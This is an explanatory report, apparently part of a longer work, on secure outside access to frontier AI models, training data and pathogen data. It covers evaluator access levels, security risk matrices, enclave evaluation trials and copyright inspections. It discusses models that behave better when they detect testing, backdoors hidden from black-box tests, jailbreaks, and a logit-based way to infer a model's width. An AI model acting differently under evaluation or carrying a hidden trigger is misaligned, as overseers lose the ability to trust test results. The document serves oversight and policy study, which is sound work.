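On 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, still described UK Biobank as waiting for approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a meeting on 16 December at which a UK Biobank trainer will explain the staged reopening and what researchers may take off the platform. The notice describes the dataset as "reopening" but doesn't say when access will return.

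UK Biobank is giving priority to researchers with existing projects. It is not accepting applications for new projects and aims to resume in late 2026. It has also stopped adding data while it improves the platform, and UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027.

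## Applying the model to research on frontier AI models

Suppose a university researcher suspects that an AI model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. If she is right, safety tests make the model look safer than it is. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to obvious tests with its answers to realistic requests, but a difference could have other causes, such as the wording of the tests. To find out whether the model recognises a test, she would want to read its activations while it handles each request, then alter them and see whether its behaviour changes.

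Like the economist, she needs detailed access to material that its holder can't safely give away. But an AI developer has to protect the model's weights, trade secrets and any dangerous capabilities, which changes what the developer would have to do under each of the Five Safes.

### What researchers need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked which kinds of access safety research depends on. They sorted access to a language model into five kinds, and later proposals draw on their scheme:

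- Sampling: sending the model prompts and collecting its answers, sometimes with the probability it gave to each possible next word.
- Fine-tuning: training the model further, for example on examples the researcher has chosen.
- Inspecting: reading its weights, activations or gradients.
- Modifying: changing those internal values and watching what happens.
- Background material, which they call "meta": training data, snapshots from earlier in training, related models of different sizes, and facts about how the developer built the model.

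A sample of 66 papers, collected in April 2023, consisted of safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller research groups had published since 2020, and papers that cited them. Of the 37 papers from companies and other private research groups, 26 studied a model that the researchers' own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did.

The kind of access also varied with the subject. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its answers. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's servers. In 23 of them, researchers studied either their own organisation's models or models that anyone could download. Evaluation research, which tests what a model can do or how safely it behaves, needed less access, and five of the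 15 evaluation papers used only an API. The search began with work from private organisations, so the sample can't show how much safety research happens inside companies.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all of them academics, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. Eight complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. One published author had attributed a model's behaviour to training on human ratings, then learned that the developer had not trained the model that way. The interviews are three years old, and freely downloadable models have improved since then, so some of the abandoned projects may now be possible without a developer's permission.

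Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs that would keep old versions of a model available, show the probabilities behind its answers, allow fine-tuning, offer families of related models, and come with more information about training. They did not include access to activations among the core features, but thought it might become essential if interpretability methods matured enough to test whether a model was safe.

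### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) groups these kinds of access into three levels. The paper is for evaluators who test models before release to see whether they could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack. The middle level is called grey-box access because it gives a partial view of the model's workings.

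| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Prompts, answers and the model's written reasoning; versions without safety training; control over whether safety filters are on | Broad topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; details of its safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2: grey-box | AL1, plus fine-tuning, probabilities for each word or part of a word, and control over how the model chooses the next one | AL1, plus deployment settings and a detailed account of the developer's own testing methods | At least 20 business days |
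| AL3: white-box | AL2, plus all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum, though they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. Evaluators have sometimes received less access than that. For example, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the code 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

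The main argument for deeper access is that black-box tests can miss dangers. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues say that a backdoor would be very hard to find from prompts alone, even for someone with the full training dataset, so more information does not make up for shallow access.

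They think developers could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. White-box access is less tested, and they say outside evaluators have not tried it on closed models. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says many evaluators receive the weights for some high-stakes tests. It adds that these evaluators tend to have close relationships with developers and may work as their employees. This could explain why the two accounts differ.

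### What could go wrong

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied the dangers of giving outsiders access. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and held three workshops. Google supported the project. The paper lists seven security risks:

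- Model theft: copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak: using prompts or other tricks to get round its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: releasing sensitive material by mistake.
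- Credential compromise: using an evaluator's stolen log-in.
- Access persistence: using an account that should have been closed.

They treat weaponisation, or using the model to cause real harm, as a possible result of these failures. Their access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. These are the ratings for four of its eight kinds of access:

| Danger | Sending prompts | Reading internals | Changing internals | Access to the computing infrastructure |
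|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated | Low |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
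| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High | High |

The paper rates even black-box access as high risk for jailbreaks, because sending prompts is the usual way to find them. The researcher's project falls under two columns, since she wants to read activations and then change them. The paper rates changing internals as the riskiest access overall, but that category includes both temporary changes to activations and permanent changes to the weights. If she worked on a separate copy inside a secure environment, her changes would not reach the developer's customers.

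The ratings come from expert opinion and published research, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of the paper's examples involve ordinary users or criminals, so they do not show how often approved researchers misuse access.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model but did not control what they did with the files. The full model weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This release was equivalent to a licensed data download and had the same weakness, which is that the provider cannot control copies after handing them over.

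RUSI's paper adopts Charnock and colleagues' three levels as a possible common language, but defines them differently. Its AL3 includes the weights and the training data. For AL3, Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and a breakdown of the training data. They say that an API could provide white-box access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer that promised "AL3 access" could therefore mean either a controlled session or a copy of the model.

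### Safe projects

Reviewers of AI research could ask the same questions about purpose and necessity as the panels that approve studies of official records. They might ask whether a researcher needs activations from every layer of the model (each successive stage of its computation) or only from a few. They could also approve only reading the activations at first, and consider allowing changes to them later.

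Some legitimate AI research proposals look alarming. An evaluator may want to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, in order to measure how much it could help an attacker who got round its refusals. The reviewers then have to judge the project's purpose and decide what happens to the altered model, which is more dangerous than the original. Deleting the altered model when the project ends would be safest, but then another team could not check the findings without repeating the training.

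The decision also depends on who sits on the panel, because a developer may have its own reasons to refuse a critical study.

### Safe people

Besides careless and dishonest users, a developer has to consider rival companies and foreign intelligence services, because a stolen model could be worth a great deal to them. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators' staff and assessing their organisation's security before giving them access. The security assessment matters because an honest researcher's laptop may be the easiest way for an attacker to reach the model.

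Visitors' memory is a bigger problem with frontier AI models than with microdata. A trade secret may be a single idea, such as how a developer filters its training data, and a visitor could remember it after one glance. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies might pass on such knowledge unintentionally.

Developers can use non-disclosure agreements, and RUSI's paper suggests terms that stop evaluators from using what they learn to compete. Broad terms like these could discourage academics and students who may later want jobs in the industry. Limiting what each person sees would burden their careers less. For example, a researcher studying the activations of a finished model does not need to know how the developer chose its training data.

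Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting log-ins with physical security keys and accounts that expire automatically, but neither measure would stop a researcher from signing in for a colleague.

### Safe settings

The three designs used for confidential records all have counterparts in research on frontier AI models. A researcher could visit the developer's offices, use a remote desktop, or send code to run on the developer's servers. The main new difficulty is the amount of computing power the model needs. A hypothetical example illustrates the scale and shows why the researcher could not simply take her data home.

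Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes. The weights then take up 2 terabytes (TB). The model has 100 layers, and at each layer it represents every token, which is a word or part of a word, as a list of 16,384 numbers. Storing those numbers at 2 bytes each takes:

16,384 × 100 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes (MB) per token.

The researcher runs 1,000 test conversations and 1,000 realistic ones, each 500 tokens long. These million tokens produce about 3.3 TB of activations. An export limit high enough for this file would also allow the entire model to be exported, since the model is 1.3 TB smaller.

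A researcher could ask for only one layer, which would reduce the file to about 33 gigabytes. But 61 exports of that size would together be as large as the full set of weights, so someone could steal the model in pieces over several projects.

The results she wants are small, so she does not need to export the activations. She could train a probe, a simple program that predicts from one layer's activations whether the conversation is a test. If probes for the middle layers are right 95% of the time on conversations not used in training, the activations contain information that separates tests from other conversations. She would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a difference in vocabulary.

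| Material | Size | Time to export at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 TB | About 550 years |
| Activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | About 900 years |
| Probes for all 100 layers | 3.3 MB | Less than a day |
| Table of the probes' accuracy | Less than 1 kilobyte | Less than a day |

A limit of 10 MB a day would therefore let her export her results but make it impractical to copy the weights. Size limits suit this work better than they would suit UK Biobank's genetic studies. The developer would also have to count exports across all accounts, since 1,000 accounts together could copy the model in under seven months.

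She could do the analysis without seeing the activations. Bucknall and Trager note that someone can train a probe without viewing the values it learns from, much as OpenSAFELY users analyse records they never see. But a remote desktop would make it easier to investigate unexpected results, such as a group of conversations on which the probe failed.

Just holding the weights in memory would take at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per processor, running them continuously for four weeks (20 business days) would cost about $50,000, more than six times the first-year project fee at the Bureau of Economic Analysis. A real experiment would probably need more processors, and whoever pays for them has a large say in which research happens.

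### Why safe data has no close equivalent

Economists can study wages using data with the names removed, but an AI developer has nothing obviously equivalent to remove from a model. The same weights may contribute to both the behaviour under study and the capabilities the developer wants to protect.

It could offer a smaller model, but that model may not show the behaviour. In seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviews, researchers raised abilities that exist only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y will stand for certain words, then using only the letters for the rest of the conversation. The largest models did this easily, while the big downloadable ones struggled. It is difficult to explain how a model does something if the available model can't do it reliably.

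A developer could also train the model to forget dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. This might be acceptable for a study of how the model does arithmetic, but in a study of dangerous capabilities it would remove what the evaluator is trying to measure. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have versions without safety training even at AL1, because safeguards can hide a capability. The economist can work with records that are safer than the originals, but the model version most useful for this research is more dangerous than the one on public sale.

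As a partial substitute, the researcher could write and test her code on a small public model, as OpenSAFELY users do with invented patient records, and run it on the frontier model only once it works. A developer might also give deeper access to an older model whose design is no longer commercially valuable. But findings about an old model may not hold for its successor, and malicious people who obtained its weights may still be able to do harm with them.

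### Safe outputs without a minimum count

Output checkers require a minimum count in each cell of a table, but AI research has no agreed equivalent. A one-sentence prompt that defeats a model's safeguards could do more harm than a large file of activations.

The researcher's accuracy table would probably raise no concern. Her probe is harder to judge. People without the model's weights could do little with it, but someone who stole them might use the probe to make the model treat every conversation as a test, or none of them. A finding that the model can help with one step in making a weapon is even harder to judge, because the public has an interest in knowing about the danger, but a full transcript could teach someone that step. A checker would need to understand both the weapon and the model.

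Results can also reveal secrets when someone combines them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use the probabilities a model returns to work out parts of its design, a risk that Nicholas Carlini and other researchers demonstrated in 2024. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its last list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the list has 16,384 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects 20,000 sets of scores can then use a standard calculation to find that only 16,384 of the sets are independent of one another. That number is the model's width, which its developer may regard as a trade secret.

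No single set of scores reveals the model's width, so a checker who looks at one file at a time would miss the problem, as with differencing between tables. A developer can make the attack harder by returning scores for only the few most likely tokens, but this also limits honest researchers.

The controls in RUSI's paper mainly govern who hears about a dangerous finding first. An evaluator who found a capability that attackers could exploit would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. A jailbreak would go through coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the owner time to fix it before publishing.

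Delaying publication is a more useful control for research on frontier models than for research on personal records, because a jailbreak may be harmless once the developer has blocked it, while a patient's diagnosis remains private. However, the same jailbreak might still work on another company's model, and a developer could postpone publication for months by promising a fix. An agreed deadline would limit such delays.

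Commercial sensitivity is the hardest ground for refusing a release, because it can cover both a secret training method and an embarrassing result. A checker might reasonably remove the method from a paper, but removing the result would defeat the purpose of outside research.

### What trials have shown

Some of the best-documented trials used PySyft, free software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined that lets outsiders run approved code on material they can't see. An early project for the Christchurch Call, a coalition against online extremism, gave four outside researchers access to the internal systems that LinkedIn and the video site DailyMotion use to recommend content to users. The project ended in November 2023, according to *OpenMined*, an entry on the British government's website. It tested the method on company software but not on a frontier model. OpenMined later tried the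 same approach on a private training dataset, as it describes in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and is now called the AI Security Institute. The test took place inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the computer can't read its contents. The enclave's chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software, which lets each party check what will happen to its material before sending it.

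The test used stand-ins for the confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. A researcher could write code using mock versions of both, and the two organisations then had to approve the code. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

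Reaching agreement therefore took most of the time, and approval would probably take longer if either side had something to lose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) concludes that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucracy as well as technical systems that can handle more work.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's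 answers.

Evaluators wanted to hide the prompts because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, deliberately or by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student seeing an exam in advance.

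The procedure works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. If necessary, each side writes its code against a mock version of the other's material.
4. Both sides send their real material into the enclave over encrypted connections. The code runs only if both approve it.
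5. The evaluator receives summary scores, and the enclave shuts down.

Either side may also want to hide part of its code. The enclave then restricts the hidden part to a list of approved commands that can't send data out, similar to the list DataSHIELD uses for health records.

The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In this trial, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, so keeping the evaluators' secrets from Google depended heavily on the chip manufacturers and the software checks. An independent cloud company would have given a clearer separation, but Google would then have had to send its weights to another company's computers.

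The trial shows that two organisations can agree to put valuable material into an enclave. It is weaker evidence for research that requires white-box access, because the evaluators saw only scores, not the model's workings. Flash Lite was also not Google's most capable model. RUSI's paper, published three months before Google announced the trial, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example of a frontier model. A very large model would need many processors working together, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the processors could leak information about the model's design.

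Who pays for the computing is less clear than how the technical procedure works. The 2024 team left negotiations over computing costs on large systems to future work. In the 2026 procedure, whoever launches the enclave pays for it. OpenMined's announcement thanks Coefficient Giving, Google, Microsoft and others for supporting its work over the years, but OpenMined does not say there who paid for the computers in this trial. Encryption should add little to the cost, since Trask, Messing and colleagues put its computing overhead below 5%. The main expense would be running a large model for weeks, which a small university group could not easily afford.

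Government institutes have also obtained deeper access through direct agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on their models' safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that the two companies gave the British institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as known weaknesses. This is evidence that developers will share sensitive material with outsiders they trust, but university researchers can't assume they would get the same terms.

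### Programmes for vetted users

Some developers also let approved people use capabilities that they restrict for everyone else. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity and trustworthiness of computer security specialists. Hurel and colleagues note that approved users get more permissive models for defensive work, but that the programme covers only cybersecurity, not other kinds of testing.

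Programmes like this let people use a model's capabilities, while research access lets them study the model itself. For example, a security engineer at a hospital might ask a permissive model to find flaws in the hospital's software. She needs to take the answer away and use it, but has no reason to examine the activations that produced it. A university researcher wants to know why the model behaves as it does, and may have no use for its advice on software.

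The controls differ as well. The developer can't hold the engineer's results until an output checker has reviewed them, because she needs the list of flaws itself, so it has to rely mainly on choosing trustworthy people and watching for misuse. The same would apply to a programme that gave vaccine scientists fuller answers about dangerous viruses. A research environment can keep far more of the model's output inside, since a study of how the model handles those questions could release only a table of percentages.

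The two kinds of access overlap when an evaluator needs a permissive version of a model to measure the most it can do. Joining a vetted-user programme might help, if its terms allowed testing and publication. The programme would not by itself provide activations, information about training, or a guarantee that the same version would remain available, so a developer could admit thousands of security specialists and have no outside researchers studying how its model works.

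## Applying the model to AI training data

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model scored well on a mathematics test because the test questions were in its training data. She needs someone to search the training data for the questions and tell her how many turned up, but she doesn't need the model's weights or activations. Statistical agencies routinely handle requests for counts, so their methods fit training data better than they fit a model.

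The holder of training data can store it, index it and log who opens it, as with any other collection of documents. Many of the documents contain personal information, which is a familiar reason to control access. Researchers often want a number, which an output checker can assess more easily than a probe or a dangerous transcript.

### How training data differs from official records

The most obvious difference is size. In a November 2024 joint court letter with a group of newspapers suing it for copyright infringement, OpenAI described its training data as several hundred terabytes of text. At six bytes a word, 300 terabytes would hold about 50 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without a break about 380,000 years to read.

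Copyright adds a problem that ONS does not have when it shows an economist a wage record. A developer that copied novels without permission could face a further claim if it sent copies to researchers. Keeping the text in a TRE reduces this risk, but a search result that quotes a whole page still reproduces that page.

Agencies publish catalogues of their datasets, and applicants choose from them. An AI developer may treat its catalogue as a trade secret because it would reveal which sources were used to build the model and in what proportions. Researchers may therefore have to apply without knowing which datasets the developer holds.

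Some training data may be illegal to possess. Text and images scraped from the web can include child sexual abuse material, and a researcher could commit an offence just by opening a file.

Finally, nobody has a list of the people in the data. UK Biobank could write to its participants after the listings appeared, and they could withdraw. Most people whose words or details are in a web-scale collection never agreed to be there and don't know that they are. Output checkers also can't count people as they normally do, because ten matching documents might describe ten people or be ten newspaper reports about one person.

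Removing identifiers is also harder, because names and addresses are scattered through sentences instead of stored in separate columns. The newspapers' lawsuit is an example, although it concerns users' ChatGPT conversations, not training data. OpenAI ran an AI redaction tool over a sample of 20 million conversations before handing them over. According to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the tool made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and the judge called the result "unusable".

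### Counting, sampling and reading

How much of the text a researcher has to see depends on her question:

| Question | Main method | What may need closer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Were the test questions in the training data? | Search count | A sample of near matches, to find reworded or translated questions |
| How much personal data is there? | Search count for patterns such as email addresses, plus a random sample | The sample, since a ten-digit number may be a phone number or a spare part |
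| Which copyrighted works did the developer copy? | Search for each work on a list | The matches, to tell a whole article from a quotation |
| Are there instructions for causing serious harm? | Search to narrow the field | Everything the search finds, because the danger depends on the meaning |

Random samples are good for estimating how much of a collection is common content, but they can easily miss rare content. If 30 documents in a random sample of 1,000 contain someone's private phone number, the true share is probably between 2% and 4%, whether the collection has a million documents or ten billion. If one document in a million gives dangerous instructions, a collection of ten billion contains 10,000 such documents, but a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of including any.

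An expert therefore has to read the suspicious documents in full, and a keyword search will miss any that use unexpected words. Investigators can identify known images of child abuse without looking at them by comparing the files' digital fingerprints with lists kept by child-protection organisations.

### How repeated counts can reveal a document

Suppose the mathematics test has 1,000 questions. The researcher submits all of them, and the developer's system counts a question as found if any 13 consecutive words from it appear in the training data. The system finds 80 questions. The model answered 76 of those 80 correctly (95%) and 644 of the other 920 (70%).

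She can infer from these figures that the model probably benefited from having seen some of the questions, but its overall score would have fallen only from 72% to about 70% if it had done no better on those 80 than on the rest. She would still have to consider whether the 80 were easier. A checker could release the figures with little worry, because they contain no text from the training data, name no source and describe no person.

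A search box that gives an exact count for any phrase is much more dangerous. Suppose a dishonest user knows that a patient's letter begins "Dear Dr Patel, I am writing because". He searches for the phrase and gets a count of one, then asks whether any of 25,000 words, half of a 50,000-word dictionary, comes next. Each search returns a one or a zero, and by halving the list each time he can find the right word in about 16 searches. A 300-word letter would take 4,800 searches, which a program running ten a second could finish in eight minutes.

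The developer could protect the letter by reporting every count below ten as "fewer than ten", since right and wrong guesses would then look the same. But a user could still rebuild a subscribers-only article that 40 other websites had copied. It would be safer to have researchers submit their whole list of phrases in advance, to release only the total, and to limit how many lists each person may submit. Staff would also have to compare lists to prevent differencing, in which a user drops one phrase and runs the rest again to learn whether that phrase was in the data.

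These rules would suit the mathematics researcher but not a novelist who wants to know whether the developer copied her book, because a count of one would fully answer her question. She would need to be able to search for her own work after showing that it is hers.

### Inspections in the copyright cases

Copyright lawsuits have given outsiders some of their closest views of a frontier developer's training data. In autumn 2024 a federal magistrate judge in California adopted a procedure for inspecting the data that OpenAI and a group of authors had agreed on. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a secure room and a computer cut off from the internet and other networks. The technology news site Futurism reported that the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco office and that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view its training data. The authors'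 representatives could take notes but could not bring in electronic devices or copy any of the data.

A New York order gives the rules in detail. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) covers data that Microsoft held for post-training OpenAI's models, meaning the later training that refines a model after it has learned from the bulk of its data. Much of the order would be familiar to the economist in the guarded room:

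- **People:** Only lawyers, experts and others cleared for the most confidential evidence may look. Microsoft gets their names five business days ahead, and they show photo identification and sign in and out.
- **Setting:** They work on a secured laptop in a secure room, with no phones, cameras or drives. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
- **Tools:** The laptop has search software. Visitors can ask for more, at their own expense and normally with seven days' notice, and Microsoft can't unreasonably refuse. Searches can run overnight.
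- **Notes:** Visitors may write down the number of hits, file sizes, match scores and the names of files, but may not copy the text.
- **Extracts:** To take out a passage for a court filing, they save it in a special folder. Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object, for example because the request is excessive. If the two sides can't agree, the visitors may go to the judge.

Visitors can therefore take counts out fairly freely but have to request any text. The order sets no minimum count and no limit on searches, which makes sense because the visitors can already read the documents on the screen. What they learn remains confidential, so such an inspection can help settle a lawsuit, but other researchers learn nothing from it.

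The newspapers' inspection of OpenAI's own data went less smoothly. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently, and it offered a controlled system that the plaintiffs could search. By 1 November, their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on it and had found millions of their works. The plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software. OpenAI replied that their badly formed searches had overloaded the system and that they had asked for hundreds of irrelevant tools, some of which did not exist.

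On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. The plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. Austin (2024) reports in eDiscovery Today that OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could no longer use the results to work out where their articles had gone. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* describes the erasure as a mistake. OpenAI disputed the plaintiffs' account, and Mealey's' *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reports an argument over whether OpenAI had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it, which would have let the plaintiffs run the searches again. Either way, a backup of the plaintiffs' work would have prevented most of the damage.

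The two sides also disagreed about who should run the searches. The newspapers wanted OpenAI to identify which of their works it had used. OpenAI objected that this meant answering almost 500 million requests about nearly 20 million works, though it offered to run some well-defined searches. After the erasure, the parties spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run.

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, largely over its handling of ChatGPT conversations. They also cite testimony from April 2026 to allege that OpenAI had searched its training data for their articles all along. They want it to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent on the inspection. The public version of the motion blacks out most of that testimony, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports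 that OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on providing evidence.

The main question, whether OpenAI's copying was lawful, is also undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting on 2 November 2026 for a ruling on summary judgment (a decision without a trial).

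### Public summaries and open collections

People who are not suing a developer can learn a little about its training data from summaries required by the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish these summaries using a template from the European Commission. They have until August 2027 to do so for models that were on the market before then.

The template asks for the amount of data only in broad bands, and the highest band for text is more than ten trillion tokens. Developers name the main public datasets they used and say whether they used licensed material, data from their own users or text generated by other models. For material scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. They also describe how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

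If its website was large enough to make the list, a newspaper can therefore find out that a developer scraped it, but not which articles the developer kept. The mathematics researcher learns nothing about her 1,000 questions. The summary is more like an agency's catalogue with some entries missing. It could still help researchers write better applications by showing them roughly what there was to search.

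Some developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group in Seattle, has done for its OLMo models. Infini-gram, a search tool that researchers there and at the University of Washington released in 2024, can count how often a phrase of any length appears in collections of trillions of tokens, usually in a fraction of a second. The institute's OLMoTrace shows where runs of words from an OLMo model's answer appear verbatim in its training data. Anyone can use such tools, without asking permission, to check whether the training data is contaminated with test questions.

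Infini-gram's index takes up more space than the text it covers, so building one for several hundred terabytes would be expensive. But a developer would have to build it only once, and every later visitor could use it instead of starting from raw files.

Open data has also let outsiders find serious problems. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory compared images listed in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of pictures, with fingerprints of known child abuse material. It confirmed about 1,000 matches, and LAION took the dataset down. As with the Australian records, people had already downloaded copies. A TRE would have allowed the same check without letting people download copies, if its operator had agreed to the search.

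Research on open collections of training data gives only indirect evidence about closed models. Many developers draw on the same public web pages, so a test question that appears in an open collection may well be in a closed one too. But outsiders can't confirm this, because developers filter the pages differently and add private sources.

### Graded access to pathogen data

In the cases discussed so far, the researcher wants to inspect existing training data. A February 2026 proposal would use secure environments earlier, to control who may train a model on certain biological data and what happens to the model afterwards.

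Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data about viruses into five "biosecurity data levels" (BDLs), according to how much they could help an AI system learn dangerous skills. The controls add up from one level to the next:

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything else in biology, which is the vast majority | None, or optional monitoring |
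| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, logs, limits on download speed |
| BDL-2 | Host range, jumps between species and evasion of tests, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, hardware keys, hidden marks to trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Spread, severity and resistance to immunity or medicines, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a TRE |
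| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening of users, inside a TRE with the strictest monitoring |

In the top two levels, a scientist would bring her code to the data and train her model inside the environment. Bloomfield and colleagues organise the controls under the Five Safes, but add biosecurity to the checks on people and outputs. Checkers would look for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as personal information. She could not export the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data.

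The worry with the epidemiologist's readmission model was that it might have memorised data about individual patients. A virus model could be dangerous even if it had memorised nothing, because an attacker would want the general patterns it had learned. Passing a membership inference test would therefore not make it safe to release. Training it with differential privacy would not make it safe either, because that method is designed to preserve general patterns.

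There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two biological models, left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting such sequences and which coronavirus variants escape immunity. This supports the claim that training data affects these capabilities, but it also shows how someone with an open model and the right data can undo the developer's precaution.

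Much of that data is already public, and the proposal would govern only newly created data. Its value therefore depends on whether future datasets will contain something existing ones lack. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous additions will be laboratory measurements linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, because genes alone are a poor guide to how a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models got much better at this, the levels would need revising.

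Restrictions could also slow medical research. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers measured how mutations affected the virus's ability to bind to human cells and evade antibodies. The upper levels might cover data of that kind. The proposal would lift restrictions for pathogens causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but vaccine designers also rely on earlier work on related viruses, and the data from that work would have been restricted.

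Scientists have had bad experiences with similar systems. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and applicants have complained of arbitrary refusals that are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules that would bind private companies as well as publicly funded scientists.

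The environments would be expensive because they would need enough secure computing power to train large models. Most existing health TREs have not attempted this, although NHS England's did for Foresight. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared platform, and user fees would help cover its running costs. Some of the listed controls are also immature. For example, nobody can yet guarantee that a hidden mark in a genetic sequence will survive editing, and it may be impossible to hide data from the researchers working with it.

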